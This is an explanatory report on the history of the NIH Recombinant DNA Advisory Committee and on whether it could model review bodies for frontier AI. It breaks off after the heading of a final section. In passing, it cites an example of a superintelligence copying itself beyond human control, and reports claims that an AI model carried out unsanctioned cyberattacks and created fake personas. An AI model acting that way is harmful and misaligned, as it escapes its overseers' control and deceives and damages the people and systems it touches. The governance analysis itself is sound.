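# The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee as a Model for AI Review Bodies

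## What was the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee?

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) was a panel of scientists and public members that, from 1974 to 2019, advised the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, on the safety of genetic engineering. The committee drafted the first US safety rules for the field and advised on the experiments that worried people most. From the 1980s it also held public debates on the first attempts to put new genes into patients. Some writers on AI governance now cite the RAC, or the system of local committees beneath it, as a model for overseeing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time).

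NIH's *About Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* dates the committee's founding to 7 October 1974. NIH (2014) credits Robert S. Stone, then the NIH director, with the decision to found it.

### Recombinant DNA and the fears of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining genetic material from different sources. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes the usual experiment. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, alongside their main chromosome. The researcher extracts these loops and cuts them open with an enzyme, then extracts and cuts DNA from another organism, such as a fly, a frog or a person, in the same way. When the researcher mixes the two in a test tube, some of the loops close around a piece of the foreign DNA. The researcher puts those loops back into bacteria, which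 copy the foreign piece along with their own genes each time they divide. The piece is usually one gene or less, under a thousandth of the bacterium's DNA, so the organism is still essentially a bacterium. By 1983 scientists had used the technique to make bacteria produce insulin, growth hormone and interferon.

The worry began with the bacterium used in most of this work, *Escherichia coli*. Strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut, where they can swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Engineered DNA might therefore leave the laboratory inside a worker and spread. It might confer resistance to an antibiotic, code for a toxin, or come from a virus that causes tumours in animals. In June 1973 scientists at a research conference on nucleic acids voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to investigate, and the Academy appointed a panel under Paul Berg, a biochemist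 at Stanford.

The panel responded in July 1974 with a one-page letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). Its eleven signatories asked scientists everywhere to hold off voluntarily on two types of experiment: those that might give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and those that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA able to copy itself in bacteria or other cells. They asked the NIH director to consider setting up an advisory committee to oversee research on the hazards, find ways of limiting the spread of the new molecules, and write guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early the next year. Several of them did such experiments themselves, and the group admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause might end some worthwhile work.

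The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with about 150 participants from 15 countries, as well as journalists. The participants agreed that most of the work could go ahead behind suitable barriers. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk and matched each class to a set of precautions, from a ban on eating in the laboratory to air locks and compulsory showers. A few experiments stayed off limits, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. Since any estimate of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first", the participants wanted the precautions to start strict and change as evidence came in. Their most original idea was biological containment, the use of bacteria so weakened that they could hardly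 survive outside the laboratory.

The committee first met the day after Asilomar ended, and its work led to the NIH Guidelines, which NIH issued in June 1976. The Guidelines set containment levels, which were graded sets of precautions matched to the judged hazard of an experiment. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes two scales. Physical containment ran from P1, roughly a hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Biological containment ran from EK1, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3, a disabled strain whose weakness researchers had confirmed in animals or people. Every permitted *E. coli* experiment needed a level on both scales. A researcher cloning a random mixture of bird DNA needed P3 and EK2, but could drop one step on either scale after purifying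 a single harmless fragment. Primate DNA required P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3. Nobody had submitted an EK3 strain by January 1977, so primate DNA experiments could be done only in the few P4 laboratories. NIH also barred six kinds of experiment for the time being, including any deliberate release of an engineered organism into the environment.

### The two-tier review system

Review under the NIH Guidelines had a local tier and a national one, and an experiment moved through them roughly as follows.

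1. The investigator compared the planned experiment with the categories in the Guidelines, estimated its hazard and chose the containment levels.
2. The university's institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviewed the plan and the laboratory. An IBC needs at least five members, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* notes, and two of them must come from outside the institution to represent the local community.
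3. Most experiments went no further. The hardest cases went up to the national committee, which discussed them and voted on a recommendation.
4. The NIH director made the decision.

Under the NIH (1994) Guidelines, experiments in the top class needed approval by the IBC, review by the national committee and approval by NIH before work could start.

This arrangement took a few years to develop. In 1976, by Singer's account, the local committee's main job was to inspect equipment and certify that it met the required standard. NIH study sections, the panels of scientists who assess grant applications, checked the investigator's judgement of the hazard. If a study section and an investigator could not agree, the dispute went to the national committee or to NIH's recombinant DNA office. Local committees took on more responsibility as the rules loosened. From January 1980, according to Johnson's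 *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982), many researchers who used the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, the host in about 80% of all studies, had only to notify their local committee and no longer had to send NIH the details.

That left the national committee to handle exceptions and new problems. It assessed each new disabled strain before the director certified it. It could also recommend an exception to the ten-litre limit on cultures that made a harmful product, if the experiment promised some direct benefit to society. It also advised on changes to the Guidelines.

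Gene therapy trials, which put genetic material into people, had their own review procedure. Investigators answered a list of more than 100 scientific and ethical questions and sent the trial plan to NIH. In the early years, every plan received a full review. By the time of the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014), committee members read each plan first, and NIH told the investigator within 15 days whether the members wanted to discuss it in public. If they did, the investigator answered written questions, gave a 15- to 20-minute presentation at the next meeting and took more questions there. NIH then sent a letter with the committee's findings to the investigator and the local review bodies.

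### Who held the power

The committee gave advice but could not permit or forbid an experiment or issue a rule. The charter NIH gave it in 2002 states that it "shall advise the Director". Accounts of the period often refer to trials that "the RAC approved". The Institute of Medicine does too, though it adds that official approval technically came from the director.

Directors used this power. After the committee delivered its draft Guidelines in December 1975, Donald Fredrickson, who was by then NIH director, called a separate meeting of scientists and public representatives in February 1976, studied the comments, sent the committee a list of questions for its April meeting and then settled the final text himself. In June 1981, Talbot reports, NIH delegated decisions on changes to the Guidelines to the director of one of its institutes. An official always made the decision, but not always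 the head of the agency.

A sharper case came in 1988, with the first human gene transfer trial to win approval. It was a marker study, in which the added gene was used to track cells and not as a treatment. The committee backed it on a split vote. *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*, a memoir by one of the investigators, recounts what followed. On 18 October the director, James Wyngaarden, ruled that a split vote was not good enough for a first attempt of this kind and asked for unanimity. The investigators supplied more data, and on 9 December the committee voted 13–0 in favour, with one abstention. A lawsuit by the activist Jeremy Rifkin then delayed the trial for several more months until NIH settled, and the team treated its first patient on 22 May 1989. The episode suggests that the committee's vote had considerable influence in practice, since Wyngaarden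 sent the question back when he could have decided it alone. But he was also free to choose how large a majority to require.

The director's own authority depended on NIH funding, because Congress never wrote the Guidelines into law. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that NIH could enforce them because it paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw its support. An institution that took NIH money for any recombinant DNA research eventually had to follow the Guidelines in all such research, including projects funded by others. A company that took no such money could choose whether to comply.

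### Members, meetings and the law on advisory committees

According to Talbot, who worked at NIH, the first committee had 14 members, all scientists. In 1976, at the committee's suggestion, NIH added two lay members, a professor of government and a bioethicist. The Institute of Medicine says instead that Fredrickson founded the committee and proposed from the start that a third of its members be non-scientists. That is hard to reconcile with Talbot's account, with NIH's naming of Stone as the founder, or with the July 1976 membership list in Singer's summary, where nearly everyone was a biologist or a physician. One member on that list, David Hogness, had signed the 1974 letter.

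NIH broadened the committee substantially under the revised Guidelines of December 1978. It enlarged the committee to 25 voting members and reserved at least six places for people who knew about law, public attitudes, the environment, public health or similar fields. On 29 December it named 14 new members, six of them non-biologists. Federal agencies with an interest in the research sent non-voting representatives, and 15 agencies were doing so by 1983.

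Brown's *Zooming Through Review*, a mid-1990s article in *The Scientist*, counted 14 independent scientists and nine public representatives, a public share of almost two in five. The NIH's *Signed RAC Charter 2011* (2011) capped the committee at 21 voting members, all appointed by the NIH director for four-year terms. By then a majority had to have expertise in relevant sciences, and at least four had to know about fields such as ethics, law or public health. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the six places of 1978 and the four of the later rules were minimums, while Brown's nine was a head count.

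The committee normally met four times a year. Its meetings were public because it was subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972, which governs any committee that Congress, the president or a federal agency sets up to give advice. According to *The Federal Advisory Committee System* (2011), such a committee must work under a clearly defined charter and have a membership "balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the functions it has to perform. It must also announce its meetings in good time in the *Federal Register*, the government's official gazette, and open them to the public unless one of a few exemptions applies. The Institute of Medicine adds that the Act also required the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee to produce detailed transcripts and give members of the public a chance to take part.

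The 2011 charter set out these duties. It expired after two years unless NIH renewed it. If officials closed any part of a meeting, NIH had to prepare a report listing the members, the dates and places of meetings, and the year's activities and recommendations. These requirements gave the committee no more power over the director, because FACA regulates how a committee gives advice, not whether anyone must take it. FACA's rules on openness also didn't apply to the other bodies that reviewed gene therapy trials. The local committees met in private, as did reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has statutory power to permit or stop drug trials.

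### Timeline

The committee spent about its first eight years on laboratory safety. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* recounts that by 1982, experience had calmed the fear of an escape and this work was winding down. That year, a presidential commission's report on genetic engineering, *Splicing Life*, suggested that the committee take on the new task of reviewing trials that transfer DNA into people. Its long decline, which *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* traces to 2016, began in 1995, when NIH and the FDA agreed to decide jointly which trials needed the committee's review. In *Sunset on the RAC*, Kahn and Mastroianni describe the last step, a proposal by the heads of both agencies to end special oversight of gene therapy. A successor committee with a wider remit, NExTRAC, took over in 2019, according to a news story reposted by the Center for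 Genetics and Society. Most of the other dates below come from the Institute of Medicine's *Historical and Policy Timelines for Recombinant DNA Technology* (2014) and from Johnson's chronology.

| Phase | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory safety | July 1974 | Berg's panel publishes the moratorium letter |
| | October 1974 | NIH establishes the committee |
| | February 1975 | Scientists meet at Asilomar; the committee holds its first meeting the next day |
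| | June 1976 | NIH issues the first Guidelines |
| | December 1978 | NIH revises the Guidelines and enlarges the committee |
| | February 1982 | The committee votes 17–3 to keep the Guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |
| Gene therapy trials | April 1983 | The committee agrees to help NIH respond to *Splicing Life* |
| | 1984 | The committee sets up a working group on gene therapy; the FDA determines that it will regulate gene therapy products |
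| | 1985 | The working group presents its first list of questions for investigators |
| | December 1988 | The committee backs the first human gene transfer trial, 13–0 |
| | 1990 | Researchers begin the first approved gene transfer study in a child with an inherited immune disorder |
| Decline | 1995 | NIH and the FDA agree that the FDA will take over routine review of trials |
| | July 1996 | NIH proposes to abolish the committee, then keeps it after public resistance |
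| | 1997 | Revised Guidelines confirm that the committee's role is advisory and that the FDA alone approves trials |
| | 1999 | Jesse Gelsinger dies while taking part in a gene therapy trial |
| | 2014 | The Institute of Medicine recommends that the committee review only truly novel trials |
| | 2016 | NIH lets local review bodies determine whether a trial warrants the committee's review |
| | 2019 | NExTRAC, the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, replaces the committee |

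## Who has proposed a similar committee for AI, and does the comparison hold?

Very few people have proposed copying the committee for AI. Sara Jordan's *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019) is the only detailed design that borrows the committee's two-tier structure, but it starts from the local biosafety committees and adds a national body on top. Other proposals borrow a single element, such as prior approval for risky research, and usually take it from another kind of review board. Most writers who compare AI with early genetic engineering propose no committee, and think more of the Asilomar conference than of the committee that followed it. The Institute of Medicine suggested in 2014 that the committee could be a model for later technologies, but writers on AI have rarely taken up the idea.

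### A design built on biosafety committees

When Jordan, a public administration scholar at Virginia Tech, wrote about AI oversight, many people had called for it but few had proposed a design. The law professor Ryan Calo wanted a Federal Robotics Commission to govern research on "software that can harm". Gary Marchant and Wendell Wallach had suggested a Governance Coordination Committee to survey public and private oversight of several new technologies, including AI. Jordan objected that such calls skipped practical questions about who should sit on a board, what level of government it should work at, and whether it should be able to stop research.

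To answer them, she compared IBCs with two other kinds of US board: institutional review boards (IRBs), which approve research on human subjects, and animal care committees, which approve research on animals. She thought the IBC might be the best fit because it was the newest of the three and dealt with the most uncertain science.

Her design has two tiers. A research institution would set up a local committee with at least seven human members. The committee would need expertise in AI design and programming, and at least one member would come from the community and have no ties to the institution. As AI systems became more capable, one member would speak for the AI, much as a vet speaks for the animals on an animal care committee. She allows that an AI system might one day fill that role. The institution would register its committee with a government body, give a formal assurance that it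 would meet common standards, and name an official responsible for compliance. A federal committee, which Congress would have to authorise, would take on the riskiest projects from the local committees. The public could look up projects in a register like those for clinical trials.

The committees would judge only the risk of harm from a specific project to people, animals, the environment or national security, not the value of AI research in general. Jordan grades this risk by adapting the four risk groups that biologists use for microbes, with one version for AI programs and another for autonomous machines.

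| Risk group | Possible harm from an AI program | Example of an AI program | Example of an autonomous machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None to welfare or decision-making | A game that adapts to the player | A robot vacuum cleaner |
| 2 | Limited, unless someone takes preventive steps in time | Autocorrect; diagnostic software that erodes doctors' own skill | A Level 3 self-driving car, which needs a driver ready to take over |
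| 3 | Significant; developers should build countermeasures at the same time | A system that forms emotional bonds with people | A Level 4 self-driving car, which needs no driver within set conditions |
| 4 | Irreparable; countermeasures are a distant prospect | A superintelligence that copies itself beyond human control | A fully autonomous humanoid robot |

The level of review depends on the project's risk group and the setting of the work. Classroom demonstrations on isolated systems are exempt, as is buying a commercial AI product to study it. Researchers need only notify the local committee of group 1 projects. A group 2 proof-of-concept test that involves no people or animals needs the committee's approval before it starts. A pilot study with volunteers also needs approval from the human-subjects board and advice from the federal committee. The local and federal committees would both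 review the most serious projects in groups 3 and 4, along with the deployment of any system that people could not correct or reliably switch off. She would also prefer the federal committee to handle research with military uses.

This is a recognisable adaptation of the NIH Guidelines, but it's vague about approval, the most important power. The Guidelines required NIH's approval for the top class of experiment, whereas Jordan asks for "review" by both tiers and doesn't say who approves. She treats final responsibility as an unsolved problem, and warns that a board without investigators, enforcement powers or a strong agency behind it will struggle to get its decisions followed. She also warns of slow bureaucracy, stacked membership and capture.

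Jordan wanted the upper-tier federal committee to review individual projects and to work like NExTRAC, the RAC's successor, but NExTRAC did not review individual projects. BioCentury's *RAC reborn as NExTRAC to advise NIH on safety, ethics* (2019) reported in April, six months before her paper came out, that the committee was ending its reviews of individual trials and turning to broad questions about new technologies. Third World Network (2020), an advocacy group, complained that NExTRAC offered the NIH director general recommendations on oversight and did not do its predecessor's job. NExTRAC also did not last. A news story reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society describes what turned out to be its last meeting, where members presented two years of work on public engagement to the NIH director, who praised it. The precedent for the upper tier is therefore the RAC before 2019, when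 it still reviewed individual trials.

A more basic problem is how to classify a general-purpose model. The same frontier system can correct spelling, advise a doctor and write software that attacks a network, so it belongs in group 2 or group 4 depending on who uses it and for what. The scheme works best for projects with one purpose, like most AI research in 2019.

### Partial borrowings

*Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024) still lists an AI Research Review Committee among theoretical proposals. Later writers have mostly adopted smaller parts of biomedical oversight. A forum post, *Biosafety Regulations (BMBL) and their relevance for AI*, draws on biosafety rules but does not propose a review committee. It suggests that a US agency assemble experts to write an AI counterpart to the standard biosafety manual, with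 input from business and the public, and that AI laboratories adopt the principle of containment.

*General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) goes further and suggests the possibility of an international body that could require approval before high-risk AI research begins. This body would have more authority than the RAC ever had, and the paper cites the IRB as its model. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) also cites IRBs, along with animal care committees, as partial models, but for protecting AI systems rather than the public from potentially harmful research.

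The US policy proposals closest to the RAC concern AI used in biology. NSCEB (2024), the US commission on biotechnology and national security, suggested that Congress let the National Institute of Standards and Technology set up an independent group to assess the risks of AI models used in biology. In July 2026 the White House adopted a weaker plan, a life-sciences policy that has a White House office convene an interagency group to monitor AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Neither plan has the RAC's combination of outside scientists, public members and open debate on individual cases.

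Current proposals for frontier AI as a whole follow models other than the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), reports that the plan before the White House in 2026 is modeled on FINRA, the industry-run body that polices US stockbrokers. The campaign group ControlAI wants a licensing regulator that charges fees, as the FDA does.

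Journalism and opinion writing usually cite Asilomar rather than the RAC. Rogers (2023), in *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI*, compares the 1974 moratorium letter with the open letters on AI, and Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference* draws lessons from Asilomar itself. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* mentions the RAC, but only as one sign that oversight and innovation can coexist. In The Hill's *What Dolly the sheep can teach us about regulating AI*, Christopher Caine and David Beier, a former biotechnology executive, draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same history and warn against overregulation and too much central control. Because the precedent has been used to support both conclusions, it needs closer study, and four authors have examined it in more detail.

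### How alike are the two cases?

Katja Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines whether people have ever prepared successfully for a danger like the ones that worry AI safety researchers. It is about the conference and covers the committee as one of the results. Grace drew six features from a conversation with Alexander Berger of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, about what made AI safety work look unpromising to him. The danger is new, few eminent scientists worry about it, and predicting it takes complicated reasoning. The remedies are of little use if the danger isn't real, there is little chance to learn by trial and error, and the work starts 15 years or more before the expected event. She then looked for each feature in the events around 1975.

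The risks from recombinant DNA resembled those from AI in four ways, at least in part. They were fairly new, though less so than the risks from AI, since familiar measures such as gloves, quarantine and hospitals would still apply to a new disease. They were hard to assess, and the debate extended into fields such as epidemiology, in which the participants probably had little training. Most of the precautions were useful only against the feared hazard, though better laboratory safety had other benefits. Learning from mistakes was dangerous because nobody can recall an organism once it has spread.

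The recombinant DNA case differs from AI risk in two ways. Leading biologists warned about the risks themselves, whereas Grace found that AI researchers seldom led the work on AI risk. The biologists were also worried about experiments they could already do, not about events 15 years off.

Both of these gaps have narrowed since 2015, and AI now looks more like recombinant DNA in 1975 than it did when Grace made the comparison. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) records that in 2023 the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton joined Sam Altman of OpenAI in a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A 2026 Washington Examiner opinion piece, *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures*, reports that 1,370 employees of prominent AI companies had signed a joint text, and urges readers to listen to them. It also reports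 that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model carried out unsanctioned cyberattacks and created fake personas.

Grace is less encouraging about whether Asilomar worked. Everyone observed the moratorium, and the safety rules lasted for decades. But the feared hazards turned out to be almost non-existent, so the case can't show how well the precautions would have worked against a real one. In her thought experiment, organisms escape from a laboratory about once a month, and strict precautions halve the chance of an outbreak. The precautions halve the problem if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but they only delay disaster by about a month if it would destroy civilisation. How reassuring the precedent is for AI therefore depends on how bad a single failure would be.

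Michael Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares genetic engineering with three other technologies that people have suggested as models for AI. Vermeer scores each technology on four characteristics and describes genetic engineering as it stood at the time of Asilomar.

| Characteristic | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
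|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing in development | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that officials can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

He finds three similarities between genetic engineering and AI. In both fields, private organisations lead development but look to national and international bodies for principles. Researchers in both often point out the risks. Gene editing in particular shares AI's large research budgets, high hopes and international reach. He also finds three differences. AI has military uses. Genetic engineering nearly always involves something physical, such as a cell culture or a patient, that existing law covers. Genetic engineers also broadly agreed that the risks were real, even when they disagreed about what to do,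 while AI researchers have no such agreement.

Vermeer then matches models to possible futures for AI. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that officials can monitor, he suggests nuclear controls as the model. If it poses little risk, he suggests the internet. If it is dangerous but almost anyone can build it, he thinks the genetic engineering model may suit it best, because tight controls like those the US once put on encryption could damage the economy without stopping AI from spreading.

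This supports an AI committee less than it first appears. Frontier models take enormous resources to build, and Vermeer says they might fit the nuclear pattern. He applies the genetic engineering model to cheap AI that runs on ordinary computers. Officials may have no physical asset to control there, but according to his own table they had one in genetic engineering. The lesson he draws is also about shared norms and trusted institutions such as the National Academies, not case-by-case review. His history goes from Asilomar to modern gene editing and skips the committee.

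The historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser question how much the scientists' restraint achieved. In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, they argue that self-policing was a small part of a much larger process, and that responsible governance came out of long negotiation with people outside science, including a citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They contrast recombinant DNA with the polygraph, or lie detector, which never had comparable oversight. Judges mostly kept it out of court, but employers could buy it freely, and by a 1983 estimate they gave job applicants and staff more than a million tests a year. Aidinoff and Kaiser see facial recognition going the same way.

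They draw three principles for AI: self-policing is not enough, oversight must extend beyond researchers, and reviews must recur. The need for recurring reviews favours a standing body over another conference, though they don't propose such a body. They would also give civil rights organisations real power in the process, well beyond the minority of seats that NIH set aside for non-scientists. Because their evidence is a handful of cases, it shows that wide negotiation accompanied a good outcome in biotechnology but can't prove that the negotiation caused it.

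Some of Grace's evidence supports their view of self-policing. Berg, James Watson and Maxine Singer, all prominent biologists, remarked that scientists tended to think their own experiments safe while accepting that other people's might not be. Robert Pollack, who had challenged Berg over the experiment that started the controversy, said he would probably have explained his worries away if the experiment had been his own. There is no obvious reason to expect AI developers to judge their own work differently.

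### Do the differences defeat the comparison?

Blue and Hogan attack the analogy most directly. They criticise a 2017 meeting, also at Asilomar, where experts invited by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, agreed on 23 principles for AI. Blue and Hogan argue that this format lets the people who build a technology decide what the debate is about, so the discussion narrows to safety and leaves out what the technology is for and who profits from it, and the public hears the conclusions afterwards. They add that participants in the original conference came to share some of these doubts. Many of its organisers attended an anniversary meeting in 2000, where those present agreed that the model no longer suited the times because opinion on biotechnology had become polarised and commercial money had given scientists conflicts of interest.

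That is a strong case against running another Asilomar, but a weaker one against a committee like the RAC, which met in public, kept open records and had lay members. Part of the criticism still applies, because the RAC also dealt mainly with safety, one experiment or trial at a time. Jordan builds the same limit into her design by telling committees to stay out of disputes about the overall value of AI research. Her committees therefore could not consider whether a model that is safe to build should be built at all.

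Asilomar's narrow scope had a purpose. Berg and David Baltimore, another of the conference's organisers, told Grace that it succeeded largely because it kept to scientific questions, and that the format is poorly suited to moral disputes such as the one over stem cells. The same seems true of a review committee, whose members can settle whether a test was adequate but have no mandate to decide what kind of economy people should live in. The objection is a reason for Congress to debate the wider questions itself while a committee still reviews safety.

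The difference in hazards matters more. The NIH Guidelines could fix containment levels before an experiment began because the biologist already knew the host bacterium and the source of the DNA. An AI developer learns much of what a model can do only after training it, so an AI committee would need to review the project before work begins, again before the company uses the model internally, and again before release. It would also have to consider deliberate misuse, including military applications, which the Asilomar organisers excluded from their agenda. These are large changes to the procedure, but outside reviewers would still judge specific cases.

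Vermeer warns policymakers against any scheme that depends mainly on controlling software or model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, because the US failed to stop the spread of encryption software. The warning is fair for models that anyone can already download. Before release, though, a frontier model is on the company's own machines, and a reviewer can still recommend withholding it. A review can do little to retrieve a model once a copy is out, but the same was true of a living organism, so the difficulty of containment doesn't rule out the comparison.

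Secrecy is a harder problem. The RAC discussed its cases in open meetings, but AI companies guard their methods, and some test results could help an attacker. On commercial secrecy, Jordan points to drug companies, which list their trials on public registers and still protect their trade secrets. An AI register could likewise show that a model exists, who built it and which safety tests it underwent. Some sessions would still have to be closed for security reasons. Aidinoff and Kaiser show the harm that too much secrecy can do. After the Second World War, US officials classified nuclear research so broadly that they hampered legitimate science and could use the rules to silence critics. An AI committee would probably have to be less open than the RAC was, and would lose some public trust as a result.

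Commercial stakes do rule out one version of the idea, a committee that depends on goodwill. Berg wrote in 2008, as quoted by Blue and Hogan, that publicly funded scientists should make common cause with the public early, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". Corporate scientists already dominate frontier AI. The evidence from biotechnology is somewhat more hopeful. Grace reports that companies followed the NIH Guidelines though they were not required to, and more rigorously than most academic laboratories, because they had strong incentives and more money to spend on safety.

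But companies were complying with rules that NIH soon relaxed, and fear of liability had helped from the start. On the last night of Asilomar, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what scientists might owe if their experiments hurt someone. By Grace's account, the talk scared the audience and encouraged it to produce recommendations the next day. AI companies have more to lose by waiting, since a delay could let a rival take the lead. Vermeer notes that when the Future of Life Institute called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, the industry promptly ignored the call, as did many of its signatories. An AI committee could still be advisory, as the RAC was, but it would have to advise an official with the power to compel companies.

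Vermeer takes the failed pause as evidence that AI lacks the agreement about risk that genetic engineers had, but they agreed less than he suggests. Watson signed the 1974 letter but soon changed his mind, and Grace records that he and two other eminent biologists, Stanley Cohen and Joshua Lederberg, voted against the organisers' statement at Asilomar. Disagreement can ruin a voluntary pause, which needs nearly everyone's cooperation, but a committee can vote and continue its work. In 1982 the RAC split 17–3 over whether to keep its own rules mandatory, and it carried on working.

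AI is a far larger field than recombinant DNA research was in 1975, but only a few companies build the most capable models. The astronomer Martin Rees told Grace that the field's small size probably made agreement easier in 1975. As the field grew, the biosafety system coped by leaving most reviews to local committees, of which Jordan counted 1,362 in 2019. Jordan feared that a single federal body would be overwhelmed if it had to review all AI research. A body that reviewed only frontier models could handle every case itself, and would need local committees more for their inside knowledge than to share the work. It would have to work quickly, however, because the plan that CFR describes allows up to thirty days for review before a model's release, and the RAC normally met four times a year.

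Developers abroad are the harder problem. Five Soviet scientists came to Asilomar and joined the consensus, and funding bodies in other countries adopted similar safety rules. Vermeer thinks international competition might be the greatest source of danger in AI, and a US committee would have no power over a foreign laboratory that chose to move faster. The RAC had no power abroad either, but governments had less reason to compete over recombinant DNA.

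## Did the committee's reviews prevent harm?

The committee's reviews improved some trials, and after a death in 1999 the committee compiled safety data from dozens of trials. There is much less evidence that it prevented dangerous experiments. Recombinant DNA research has caused no known harm to public health, as the committee's defenders often point out, but this doesn't show that review was the reason.

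### The clean record in the laboratory

NIH officials came to think the original fears were exaggerated. NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000), written by an expert working group after the 1999 death, recounts that NIH revised the Guidelines several times between 1979 and 1983 as the risks proved lower than expected. In 1991 NIH handed oversight of environmental releases to the Department of Agriculture and the Environmental Protection Agency because the feared dangers to the public had not appeared.

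A clean record could mean that containment worked or, as Grace noted of the Asilomar precautions, that there was little danger to contain. If the precautions had been containing a serious hazard, people should have started to fall ill as NIH relaxed them. Much of the work with *E. coli* went ahead under lighter rules from 1980, and no outbreak followed. Laboratory experiments that tested the feared hazards also suggested that the danger was small. But the relaxation is a weak test of the rules as a whole, because NIH started with the work it had most reason to think safe. Review may have prevented an accident with a rarer, more dangerous organism, though there is no known example.

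### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapy is a better test, because people did come to harm. The most important case was a trial for ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency, a rare inherited disorder in which the liver lacks an enzyme that clears ammonia. Babies who make none of the enzyme usually die. People who make some can often stay well on drugs and a low-protein diet, though a bad episode can put them in a coma. A team at the University of Pennsylvania planned to use a disabled adenovirus, a common type of virus, to carry a working copy of the gene to the liver. The trial was designed to find a safe dose, so the volunteers could not expect to benefit.

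The committee discussed the plan in December 1995, when its vote was still part of NIH's approval process. Robert Erickson, one of the reviewers, objected that many of the intended volunteers were nearly free of symptoms. In baboons, the virus had caused a twelvefold rise in the enzymes that leak from a damaged liver, and he warned that a similar injury could bring on a crisis in these patients. He preferred to treat children whose lives were in danger, and to inject the virus into a vein instead of through a catheter in the artery that feeds the liver. Rochelle Hirschhorn, another reviewer, suggested more animal studies with newer versions of the virus before anyone tried it in people. Stephen Straus thought it hard to justify giving the virus to relatively healthy people.

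The investigators chose adults because adults could give their own consent, and because in a dying baby it would be hard to tell the effects of the virus from those of the disease. Steinbrook (2008), in *The Gelsinger Case*, thinks the investigators could have defended choosing either adults or babies, but would have been open to criticism either way.

Most of Erickson's doubts eased during the discussion, and he proposed approval himself. The motion passed 12 to 1, with 4 abstentions, on five conditions. The team had to inject the virus into a vein, specify which symptom-free carriers of the disorder it would exclude, isolate patients until they stopped shedding the virus, turn away anyone with hepatitis B or C, and revise the consent form.

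The change of route did not last. The FDA asked for animal tests of the vein injection, and the virus turned up in the ovaries of mice. Under the committee's policy at the time, any trace of the virus in reproductive organs was a reason to stop, so the FDA put the trial on hold. The investigators went back to the liver artery with a newer version of the virus and did not tell the committee. Mark Batshaw, one of the lead investigators, apologised to the committee for this in December 1999.

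Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, received the virus on 13 September 1999 and died four days later after a massive immune reaction. He was the last of 18 people to receive it and the second to receive the highest dose. His was the first death that doctors attributed directly to gene transfer.

Much went wrong after approval. By Steinbrook's account, Gelsinger's liver was working too poorly on the day of the infusion for him to qualify. Earlier volunteers had suffered liver reactions severe enough to require a pause under the trial's rules, but the team did not promptly notify the FDA. It also did not tell volunteers that monkeys had died at higher doses. In a letter about the trial, the FDA describes another volunteer whose antibody level should have kept them out. The team infused this volunteer about two weeks after FDA staff refused to drop the antibody criterion.

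James Wilson, who directed the institute behind the trial, had helped found a company with rights to market his discoveries. He and his family owned 30% of it. He denied that money had influenced any clinical decision. In 2005 the university and a partner hospital together paid just over $1 million to settle federal civil charges, without accepting the government's allegations.

Gelsinger might well have died even if the team had kept to all five conditions. FDA staff later reported that the virus damaged animals' livers above a threshold dose, however it entered the body. A ban on symptom-free carriers wouldn't have excluded him, because he had symptoms and had been in a coma and on a ventilator nine months earlier. Hirschhorn had considered men with partial deficiency suitable to study. Refusing to enrol stable adults would have protected him, but the alternative was to try the virus on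 sick babies. The members were right to worry about the virus, but they mainly feared liver damage, and Gelsinger died of a runaway immune reaction.

### The 652 missing reports

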